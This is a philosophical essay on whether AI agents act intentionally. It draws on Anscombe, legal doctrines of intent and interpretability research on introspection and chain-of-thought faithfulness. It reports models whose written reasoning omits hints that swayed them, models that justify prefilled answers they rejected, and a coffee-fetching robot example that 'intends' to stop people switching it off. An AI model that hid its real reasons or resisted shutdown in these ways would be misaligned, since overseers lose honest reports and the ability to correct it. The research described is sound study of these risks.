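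For this reason, Friedman and Duede want researchers to start by observing a model's behaviour while varying the prompts, the developer's instructions, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model can see. They compare this with research on fish that use an electric field to find their way in the dark. Scientists had studied one of the fish's responses by applying signals to its whole body. They did not realise that prey affects a much smaller part of the field until they watched the fish catching it. They then tried smaller signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

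The best reply is that behaviour alone is also too fragile to rely on. Gemma and Llama can both complete a rhyming couplet, and nobody could tell from reading the verses that only Gemma was using a state at the line break. Ma and Rui found this difference by changing activations. Their experiment and the Anthropic study also depended on behaviour, since both measured how the model finished the line. Friedman and Duede say that such work may produce important results, but they expect it to be a smaller part of the answer than its supporters do.

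Their objection is strongest when a conclusion rests on one kind of task. A rhyming couplet gives a model little chance to show commitment, because nothing can go wrong between the line break and “rabbit”, where the task ends. An agent booking travel might find that the train has sold out or that the meeting has moved to the afternoon. If researchers could identify a state that seems to represent the goal of getting the user to Leeds, they could test whether it keeps guiding the agent through such changes, and whether altering it makes the agent book a different destination. Arghal and colleagues began this work by studying both behaviour and activations in their maze.

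## Knowing what one is doing and why

We can often find out whether someone did something on purpose by asking them. A woman at a ticket machine can tell us that she is buying a ticket and that she wants to be in Leeds by ten, without first studying her own behaviour. Anscombe thought this kind of knowledge was part of what makes an action intentional. If she was right, a system with a plan in its activations, like the rhyme Claude picked in advance, would also have to know what it is doing to act intentionally.

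### The question “Why?”

On Anscombe's account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Suppose someone knocks a cup off the table and explains that a face at the window made her jump. She has given a cause, but no reason. *Final models* (2023) describes this as a distinction between causal answers and teleological ones, which name the end an action serves. It reports that for Anscombe neither kind reduces to the other.

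People can also reject the question "Why?" If we ask a man why he is standing on the hose and he answers "I didn't know I was", he isn't standing on it intentionally. But if he answers "No particular reason", he accepts the question, much as "none" is a proper answer to someone who asks how much money you have on you.

In one version of Anscombe's pump example, a man wants to kill the people in a house. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the water tank and poisoning the people inside. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he can answer that he is filling the tank, and so on up to the poisoning. Like Davidson's man at the light switch, he performs one action that fits several descriptions. He is also casting a shadow on some rocks. If he hasn't noticed the shadow, he will reject the question of why he is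 casting it, so he isn't casting it intentionally.

### Knowing without looking

The man doesn't need to watch his arm to know that he is pumping. Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*. A bystander learns what the man is doing by looking, whereas the man's own idea of what he is doing helps to make it happen. Borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, Anscombe described practical knowledge as “the cause of what it understands”. She imagined someone who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders, without seeing the site. If the builders do something else, the mistake is in the building, just as the shopper's mistake was in buying margarine.

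Asking a language agent tells us less, because a language model can always produce an answer to "Why?". Suppose the booking agent answers that the 8:15 was the cheapest train that arrives before ten. This may be a plausible story based on the booking transcript and on what people generally write about buying tickets. Anyone with the same transcript could have come up with it. The answer could express practical knowledge only if it draws on the internal state that led the agent to buy the ticket, so that a different state would have led to a different answer.

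In the Anthropic study of rhyming verse, researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it made up an explanation. It described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. In fact, one part of the network had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But the man at the pump doesn't know what his nerves are doing either. Anscombe required him to know what he was doing and why, and someone can know that she is adding two numbers without knowing how her brain does it.

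### “Did you mean to say that?”

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether a model's reports about its own output draw on earlier internal states. The experiment used *prefilling*, in which someone else writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model receives those words as part of its own turn.

Lindsey gave models a short line, such as “The painting hung crookedly on the wall”, and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in a random word, such as “bread”, as their answer, and asked whether they had meant to say it or said it by accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

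A model could work this out by reading the line again and judging that “bread” is an unlikely response. Or it could consult the activations it computed while it first read the line, which already contained a prediction of its answer. To tell these apart, Lindsey changed the activations and left the text alone:

1. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered “Tell me about bread”, and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave him a list of numbers that stood for the concept of bread.
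2. He added those numbers to the model's activations at the tokens of the line about the painting, before the word “bread”.
3. He asked again whether the model had meant to say “bread”.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of lines and words, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each reply disowned the word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when he had planted the matching concept. It also explained why the word had come to mind, although he had chosen the word at random. In the "bread" example, it started to explain, then abandoned the explanation as too strange.

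Several checks support the result. Planting the concept after the word, during the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. The model could still repeat the original line, so the planted concept hadn't replaced what it had read. Lindsey also planted unrelated concepts for comparison, so the effect doesn't come simply from disturbing the network.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of them, and smaller in many of the others. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when he planted the concept slightly more than halfway through the network's layers. Planting it about two-thirds of the way through didn't work, though that was the best layer for a separate test, in which Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed a planted thought. In that test, with the best settings, Opus 4.1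 noticed the thought and named it correctly in only about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without a planted thought, it never reported one.

Lindsey calls these abilities “highly unreliable and context-dependent”. He used only a few wordings for each test, and models never encounter planted concepts in training. The numbers for “bread” might also represent more than bread in the network. He doubts that the results require any general ability to introspect. A narrow mechanism that checks how well a word fits the model's earlier activations would be enough to produce them. Such a mechanism would also help a model notice prefills, which people use to get around its safety training.

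### What the model is checking

The experiment shows that a model's answer can depend on more than the transcript. But here the answer was false, because Lindsey had supplied the word. Practical knowledge has to help produce the action, whereas the planted state only affected what the model reported afterwards.

It is also unclear whether the model was checking what it had intended or only what it had predicted. The two are hard to separate when a model writes its own reply, because the program picks each word from the network's predictions. People can predict an action without intending it. For example, a typist who often types “teh” could predict the slip and still deny that she meant it. Researchers could look for a mistake that a model makes predictably and see whether it disowns the mistake as readily as it disowned “bread”.

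*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) examines in more detail how models detect prefills. The researchers changed the information a model had stored while reading the user's message, without changing its answer. Suppose a model asked to name any food answers "pizza" and correctly reports that nobody prefilled the answer. If the researchers replace its stored information with that from a request for a different, specific food, the model may report that someone else wrote "pizza". They produced such false reports in all eight subject areas they tested. The change could work even after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model compares the answer with the stored information only when asked who wrote it.

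This is more like checking a basket against a shopping list at the till than knowing what one is putting in the basket. It isn't worthless, though, since someone who has just said the wrong name may also have to think back to what she was about to say.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect planted concepts, but raises a more basic doubt about whether they represent their own states or merely respond to something irregular. A listener can notice a wrong note without thinking about her own mind. The paper also reports a criticism by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models could detect that something had been planted but often couldn't identify it and named common words instead.

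That criticism is weaker against the "bread" experiment, because a matching concept had an effect that an unrelated one didn't. But the doubt about irregularity remains, since "bread" may have seemed less out of place once the activations before it were related to bread.

Models' denials are not fully reliable either. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted concepts in Qwen models, and the network's internal probabilities showed signs of detection even when the models' replies denied it. Further training can improve such reports. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained a model that detected up to 95.5% of planted concepts and correctly named 71.2% of those it hadn't seen in training. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that training may add a new mechanism for the task rather than reveal an ability the model already had.

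### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

If an agent's chain of thought gives its reasons, we don't need to ask it why afterwards. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it states what actually led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

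Models trained to reason may still describe their reasoning more faithfully than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three such models substantially more faithful, but the study used only one type of hint, which relied on the models' tendency to agree with the user.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a different test on 16 leading models. A reasoning step counts as unnecessary if the model gives the same answer without it, and as sufficient if the model can reach the answer from that step alone. When one step is sufficient, the others may have played no part in producing the answer. Most of the models produced what the paper calls "decorative" reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini did much better. On five of six tasks, 74–88% of its steps were necessary, and almost none were sufficient alone. On medical exam questions, only 24% were necessary. For Gemini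 2.5 Pro, 54% of steps were necessary on school mathematics problems.

But a step can state the real reason even if deleting it doesn't change the answer. Without "The 8:15 is £32, which is under the limit", the booking agent may read the fare again in the search results and buy the same ticket, and the fare would still be why it chose the train. A necessary step can also leave something out, such as a preference for whatever comes first in a list. Deleting steps shows whether the written text helps to produce the answer, and the tests with hints show whether the text omits something else that did. A faithful explanation of an action would have to pass both kinds of test.

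### Words a model is ready to output

In July 2026, Anthropic published research that looks for reasons a model hasn't written down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. For each layer of the network they calculated

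*J* = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(activations at this layer).

The Jacobian lens uses *J*, an average over a thousand prompts, to estimate how a small change at one layer usually affects the network's output at the current token or later ones. Applying *J* to the current activations and converting the result into scores gives a ranked list of words.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high among its representations just before it named the sport. When they replaced the representation of soccer with that of rugby, it answered "rugby". The model also used such representations in its unwritten reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represented "spider", though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap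 produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

In the experiment most relevant to Anscombe, the model chose between A and B. The researchers showed it its past choices, told it the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Before it answered, words such as "repeat" or "switch" were high on its list, and swapping their representations reversed its choice. So a state the model was ready to put into words also helped produce its choice, as practical knowledge has to. But the model could only answer with one letter, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have given the right reason for its choice.

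Not everything a model does depends on these representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Its continued use of Spanish therefore did not depend on the representation it used to name the language.

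A model may also defend a choice that conflicts with its internal state. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then prefilled its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" immediately became prominent on the list. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to give reasons for the option it hadn't chosen, without mentioning any objection.

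The method mostly finds concepts with one-word names, and it doesn't show how they fit together. We couldn't tell from a list containing “ticket”, “Leeds” and “ten” whether the agent was buying the ticket in order to reach Leeds by ten, which is what we'd need to know to answer Anscombe's question.

Anthropic also invited outside researchers to respond and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced the core findings in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but expects the Jacobian lens to miss some of that memory's contents and to produce false positives.

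Butlin and colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, see strong evidence that some of a model's representations are available for both reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a unified whole, since separate mechanisms might make different representations available. If so, a model might know what it is doing in one kind of task but not in another.

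### People make up reasons too

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of human consciousness inspired the research, point out in their commentary that human introspection is limited too. They think it works mainly for slow, step-by-step thought, and that people often invent explanations for the rest.

In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. In a "choice blindness" experiment that Dehaene and Naccache cite, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly switched the photographs and handed them the other face. Most people didn't notice the switch, and they gave reasons for preferring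 the face they had turned down.

It would therefore be unfair to require that a model always know what influenced it. But although the shoppers were wrong about why one pair appealed to them, they still knew that they were choosing stockings, so their mistake doesn't show that people lack practical knowledge. Choice blindness comes closer to showing that, because the participants were wrong about what they had chosen. Lindsey's models usually disowned a word they hadn't produced, though a random word is much easier to spot than a similar face.

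Anscombe's condition may be too strong even for people who make no such mistakes. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies but doesn't know whether he is succeeding. If all ten come out, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. The same goes for Bratman when he hits a target in his video game. Defenders of Anscombe reply that the copyist at least knows that he is writing and pressing hard. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the condition to require only that an agent know what it is doing under some description. The agent can then do other things intentionally without being sure that it is doing them.

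Intentional action doesn't always require the ability to answer "Why?" in words. Anscombe herself thought that a cat stalking a bird has intentions, although the cat can't express them. Two parts of her account seem worth keeping: the agent's grasp of what it is doing guides the action, and any explanation the agent can give comes from that same grasp.

We could test the booking agent for this. Suppose researchers found an internal state that seemed to represent the purpose of getting the user to Leeds by ten, and replaced it with one that represented paying as little as possible. If the agent then bought a cheaper, later ticket and gave the price as its reason, its explanation would plausibly draw on what guided the purchase. If only the explanation changed, it was probably made up. If only the purchase changed, the agent would be more like the cat, with a purpose that guides what it does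 but that it can't report.

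## Intended, foreseen and accidental outcomes in law and blame

Courts often have to decide what a person intended without trusting that person's own account. An English trial judge once reminded a jury that “you cannot take the top of a man's head off” and look inside. Jurors have to infer intent from what the person did and said, and from the circumstances. They also have to consider results that the person foresaw but didn't aim at. For example, a booking agent that takes the last cheap seat may foresee that the next customer will pay a higher fare without aiming at that result.

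In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) reviewed how English and American law treat intended, foreseen and accidental outcomes, to find definitions of intent that would also fit a machine. Researchers can inspect the inner workings of an algorithm, which jurors can't do with a defendant's mind, but they need to know what to look for.

### A bomb on a plane

In an example from the Law Commission, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance when it blows up. He has nothing against the passengers, but he knows the explosion will almost certainly kill them.

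*Direct intent* covers what a person aims at. A man who destroys a plane to collect money directly intends both to get the money and to destroy the plane, because destroying it is his means of getting the money. Similarly, an English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption still intended to corrupt a public official. A person can also directly intend an unlikely result. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits his target, intended to shoot him.

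*Oblique intent* covers the passengers' deaths. The bomber would be just as happy if they all parachuted to safety, so killing them is not part of his purpose. But a jury in England may find that he intended to kill them if their deaths were virtually certain and he knew it, which can be enough for murder. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, calls this acting "knowingly" and ranks it just below acting "purposely".

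Suppose instead that he sets the bomb to go off at night in a locked hangar, knowing that a cleaner sometimes works late, and the bomb kills her. He was *reckless*, because he consciously took an unjustifiable risk. If he never thought of the cleaner, but a reasonable person would have, he was only negligent.

In an *accident*, the man loads a crate that he has every reason to think is safe, but it catches fire in flight and people die. He didn't intend the deaths, even if he is later glad of the insurance money.

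Ashton uses an unreliable bomb to show why oblique intent needs careful wording. If the bomb has a one in ten chance of exploding, then

P(deaths | he plants the bomb) = 0.1, but P(deaths | the bomb explodes) ≈ 1.

If only the probability given his action counted, the bomber could avoid a finding of oblique intent by buying a cheap bomb that might not go off. Ashton therefore says that someone obliquely intends a side effect if he thinks it almost certain given either his action or the success of his plan. A bomber whose device turned out to be a dud, or a fake sold to him by the police, had the same intention, because the test uses the probability as he saw it.

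### Ashton's seven requirements

Ashton's preprint lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent, but the published version of 2022 has seven. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) summarises them, roughly as follows:

1. *Knowledge of causal effect.* An agent intends a result of its action only if it foresees that result, which rules out freak accidents.
2. *Foreseeable, not likely.* An agent can directly intend a result that it thinks improbable, as the distant assassin did.
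3. *Subjective judgement.* What matters is what the agent itself foresaw and thought would cause what, even if it was wrong.
4. *Independence from success.* An agent that fails may have intended just as much as one that succeeds.
5. *Means-end consistency.* An agent that directly intends an end also directly intends the steps it must bring about to reach it.
6. *Side effects.* An agent can obliquely intend a result that it doesn't want, such as the passengers' deaths.
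7. *Commitment.* An agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives a formal definition that is meant to satisfy all of these except the sixth.

Several of the requirements are in tension. The sixth prevents a bomber from excusing himself by saying that he only wanted the money. But the first and third excuse an algorithm with a poor model of the world, because it foresees very little. Ashton even considers that an algorithm might misjudge probabilities in a way that keeps it from directly intending crimes. Jurors wouldn't believe a man who claimed not to know that bombs kill people, because they can assume he shares their common sense, but they have no such guide to what a machine knows.

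The fifth and sixth requirements depend on the distinction between directly intended results and foreseen side effects, and a small change in the facts can turn a side effect into an intended result. If the insurance paid out only when a passenger died, the deaths would become the bomber's means, and he would directly intend them. To apply both requirements to a machine, we need to know which results its plan depended on.

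The sixth also conflicts with commitment in the seventh, at least as Bratman understands it. Like the marathon runner with his sneakers, the bomber isn't disposed to look for ways to bring about the side effect. If a couple of passengers missed the flight, he wouldn't go after them. On Bratman's view he therefore doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, whereas an English jury could find that he does.

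Combining commitment with independence from success also has an odd consequence for an algorithm with a fixed policy, meaning a set rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The algorithm is arguably committed to whatever its policy would make it do, even in situations that never arise. Ashton points out that such a system might already be attempting a crime when its owner switches it on, and compares this to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*.

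Ashton's preprint also gives a definition of direct intent that seems too broad. An agent can meet its condition about aims just by having had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause the result. The condition is meant to cover a gunman who fires at someone's head and says he wasn't aiming to hurt him. But the booking agent could also have chosen not to book the last cheap seat. If it foresaw the effect on the next customer, it would directly intend her to pay more, and hardly any foreseen side effect would count as only obliquely intended.

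### A learner that predicts nothing

It is hard to see how an agent could intend anything without predicting what its actions will do. Some reinforcement-learning systems seem to make no such predictions. A *model-based* system uses a model of the world to predict where each action would lead. A *model-free* system has no such model. It learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and after training it looks up the action in its policy.

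Suppose a ticket reseller uses a model-free system to set prices and rewards it for profit. Whenever a small rival appeared during training, selling at a loss for a month paid off later because the rival closed. The system now cuts its prices whenever it detects a new rival. Competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business, so it matters whether the system intends that.

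The legal philosopher R. A. Duff gives three conditions for doing something with the intention of bringing about an outcome:

- The agent wants the outcome.
- It believes that the action might bring the outcome about.
- It acts because of that belief.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that a model-free system can meet all three, since none mentions planning. The reward gives our pricing system something like a desire for profit. Training made price cuts more likely because they led to profit, and this learned tendency is something like a belief that they work. The system then acts on the resulting policy. Closing the rival was a necessary step towards the profit, so by means-end consistency the system would also intend the closure.

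The obvious objection is that the system foresees nothing, since it doesn't know that the rival will close, or even that rivals exist. Ashton and Franklin concede that they may be “stretching belief too far”, and that a model-free system cannot predict what its actions will change. Such a system therefore appears to fail the first of Ashton's own requirements.

One of their two replies is that people do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating, as when a driver changes gear while thinking about dinner. But the philosopher Markus Schlosser, whose account of habit they use, says that the person must have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even if long ago. The driver had such an intention when learning to change gear, but the pricing system never had one.

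The other reply uses a test that Duff also proposes, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. Many reinforcement-learning systems have a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from a situation. If the rival survived and profits fell short of the estimate, we could call the system disappointed. But the estimate is only an amount of reward, and profits could fall short by the same amount because fewer people were travelling. The shortfall therefore doesn't show that the system was aiming to make the rival close.

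Ashton and Franklin suggest that we may be able to call such a system intentional only if we consider it together with its training environment. The environment contains the missing fact that rivals close when the reseller undercuts them. That fact explains why the system cuts its prices, but it doesn't show that it is trying to close anyone down.

But “model-free” describes how a system learned, and the network might still have formed a model of its surroundings, as Othello-GPT did of its board. Researchers would have to look inside the pricing system before concluding that it foresees nothing. The objection applies even less to the booking agent, which can work out from a rail company's rules what will happen if it cancels a ticket.

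### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Courts may not need to decide whether an AI model really has intentions. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool courts use to decide who is responsible, and has never been simply a report on someone's state of mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man named Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it, judging his intent by how his words and conduct would reasonably seem to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, by attributing to the company what its employees knew or intended.

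Gervais and Nay ask when it would serve a particular legal purpose to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They separate this question, which concerns *attribution*, from *status*, which is whether the system is a legal person with rights. A system's conduct can count as intentional without making the system a legal person, and the people or companies behind it remain responsible.

The answer can differ from one area of law to another. If the booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket, the user can't escape the contract by arguing that nobody reviewed the order. American statutes allow "electronic agents" to form contracts, and according to Gervais and Nay, the user's decision to deploy the agent supplies the intent. This doesn't mean the agent could be guilty of theft if it used the wrong card.

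They also tested whether an AI agent shows the signs from which courts infer purpose in people. They asked the agent to build server software with a login system and caused failures along the way, including missing components, file permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It did best when all four kinds of failure were active at once, because it then abandoned its approach and tried something new.

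The experiment is good evidence that the agent persists, at least on one kind of task. If a person tried one route after another into a locked building, a jury would probably doubt that he had entered by accident. But the agent's goal came from the prompt, and the experiment didn't test whether the agent would drop that goal if it had a reason to. Gervais and Nay don't claim to have shown that the agent “really” intends anything.

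Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume instead that today's AI programs don't have intentions as people do. They worry that anyone could then avoid liability for an intentional wrong by getting a program to do it. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and that courts hold the people who design and use it to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

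Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes, and it invents several. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask what a language model knew or disregarded. They would treat the model more like a defective product, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care to prevent such answers.

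Gervais and Nay's proposal is closer to Ayres and Balkin's than they suggest. They cite it as an example of denying that AI systems can have intentions, but both proposals allow courts to ascribe intentions to machines while keeping responsibility with people. The proposals differ more over what counts as evidence. Suppose the booking agent makes a false claim for a refund, then tries four more after the rail company rejects it. Gervais and Nay would treat this persistence as a reason to call the fraud intentional, whereas Ayres and Balkin would mainly ask whether the fraud was foreseeable and whether the people responsible took enough care to prevent it.

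English law once made a similar presumption, that people intend the natural consequences of what they do. According to Ashton, the law soon dropped this presumption because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin can reply that we judge people by what they actually had in mind partly to protect their liberty. People might keep quiet about important matters if they feared punishment for an honest mistake, but a chatbot doesn't have that fear.

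Either proposal might help a court reach a fair result, but a presumption of intent is not evidence that the intent existed. Similarly, a court can hold Zehmer to the sale even if he was joking.

### How blame affects judgements of intent

Juries apply their everyday idea of intention, which seems to depend partly on whether they disapprove of what happened. In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reprinted in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, a company chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Did he harm it intentionally?

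In 2003, Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a programme for profit, knowing but not caring that it will harm the environment. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that 82% of the 39 people who read this story said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Another 39 read a version in which the programme would help the environment, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. A second story, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, produced a similar gap of 77% to 30%. This difference is known as the *Knobe effect*.

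Researchers disagree about the cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues that emotion leads people to call bad side effects intentional, while a sense of what is statistically normal leads them to deny that good ones are. The subtitle of *Cold Side-Effect Effect* denies that emotion explains the influence of moral considerations. Either way, the effect is awkward for the law, which uses intent to decide how much to blame someone. If people already blame that person when they judge intent, the reasoning is partly circular.

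The same could happen with machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they blamed the system much more than the user (78.4 against 45) and rated it as more of a cause (80.4 against 42.2). The study measured blame, causation and foreseeability rather than intent, and it had no version with a good outcome for comparison. Ashton and Franklin report that in their own experiments, then unpublished, people ascribed intent only slightly differently when the actor was an algorithm.

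Asking a language model to judge intent doesn't avoid the problem. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found little sign of the Knobe effect in models that had only been through the first stage of training, but further training strengthened it in every model tested. So if a booking agent does something harmful, neither public opinion nor another model's verdict reliably shows whether it acted on purpose.

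### Is sampling choosing?

People may readily blame an AI system, but Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it is never morally responsible. The argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.
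2. An agent of this kind needs intrinsic (or original) intentionality, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Being such an agent is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned. It depends on being the author of an action rather than on being unpredictable.
4. Transformers lack intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own.
5. So transformers are not morally responsible for anything.

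The paper's title comes from its defence of the fourth premise. The program that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that this is no more a choice than drawing lots is.

That is right about randomness, but someone can think the booking agent chose the 8:15 without thinking that the random draw was the choice. Developers can set the program to always take the most probable token, which removes the draw. We would still want to know why "8:15" was the most probable, and whether the fare affected that.

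Keshet answers that the model follows statistical patterns learned from text, and that sampling plays no part in its training. This describes only the first stage of training, since reinforcement learning rewards responses that the model generated by sampling.

Functionalists would say that a transformer with the right organisation has mental states. Keshet replies that even if a system's inputs and outputs match a person's, its states may not mean anything to the system itself. But functionalists also care about how a system's internal states affect one another, which can differ between systems with the same inputs and outputs. The rest of the reply is Searle's claim that no functional organisation is enough for a mind, which functionalists deny.

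Compatibilists think an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as the process that produced it was sensitive to reasons. Keshet accepts this, but argues that transformers respond to correlations and not to reasons. It isn't obvious that transformers can't do both, since people respond to reasons through their neurons even though no single neuron understands reasons. An AI booking agent that drops the 8:15 train when the fare rises has responded to at least one fact that counts against that train.

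Keshet is more convincing in saying that an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. The Claude models that disowned the word “bread” did distinguish their own output from someone else's, but unreliably, and recognising a word as one's own requires much less than being committed to it.

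Even if Keshet is right about what moral responsibility requires, acting intentionally may require much less. A toddler who hides her brother's shoe does it on purpose, though nobody would hold her morally responsible. The booking agent might likewise buy a ticket intentionally without being morally responsible for it, unless Keshet is also right that its states aren't really about tickets.

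## A causal test of which outcomes a system intends

Suppose the booking agent is about to pay for the 8:15 train when it learns that a colleague has already bought the user a seat on it. If the agent closes the page without paying, it was presumably going to pay so that the user would have a ticket. If it pays anyway, as the weekday script would, it had some other reason or none.

*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and four co-authors, builds a definition on this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

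This definition covers only one of the three uses of “intention” that Anscombe distinguished, the intention with which someone acts. It is meant to determine what Alice is watering the plants for, not whether she is watering them on purpose.

### What if it happened anyway?

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If something else were certain to wreck the car whatever he did, he would still want to start the fire for the money, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. But if the insurer were certain to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to burn down his garage, so he did intend to get the money.

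The same reasoning applies to the steps of a plan. A robot assigned to fetch coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. If someone guaranteed it the beans, it could skip getting them, so it intends to get them. It also intends to stop people from switching it off, although nobody gave it that goal. Ward's group count this as a strength of the definition, because AI safety researchers worry about goals that a system adopts only as means to other goals.

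When an agent acts for several reasons, guaranteeing one outcome may not be enough to change its choice. Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5. Giving is then worth 12 − 5 = 7, and keeping the money is worth 0. If she were certain to get any one of the benefits anyway, keeping the money would be worth 4, still less than 7. If she were certain to get any two, keeping the money would be worth 8, so she would keep it. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three.

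The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. If we added the newsletter to one of the pairs, keeping the money would still be worth 8, but the newsletter would contribute nothing to that value. The definition therefore counts only the smallest sets of outcomes that are enough to make the alternative as good.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version

Ward's group adapted their definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a person intends an outcome of his action if he would have acted differently had the action not affected whether the outcome occurred. To work out what he would have done instead, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume he always picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely he thinks each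 one is.

They apply this kind of reasoning to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a man can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the side track loops back to the main line, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. People usually find pulling the lever less acceptable in the loop version.

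Suppose each death counts as −1, so that pulling the lever is worth −1 in both cases. Now suppose the trolley were certain to hit the one man whether or not the lever was pulled. With the ordinary side track, leaving the lever alone would then be worth −6, since all six would die. The man at the lever would still have a reason to pull it, so he doesn't intend the trolley to hit anyone. With the loop, hitting the one man stops the trolley, so leaving the lever alone would be worth −1, the same as pulling it. The man at the lever would then have no reason to pull it, so he does intend the trolley to hit the one man.

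Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately. For an action compared with one alternative, the degree of blame for an outcome is

δ × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*.

Here δ is how much more likely the action made the outcome than the alternative would have. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the person, or zero if it would have cost no more. *N* is a number larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less an extra cost reduces the blame. The person's overall blame is the highest value across the alternatives. If Bob's fire was certain to destroy Alice's car, and leaving the garage alone would have posed no risk to the car and cost him no more, his blame for destroying it is 1, the maximum, even though he didn't intend to.

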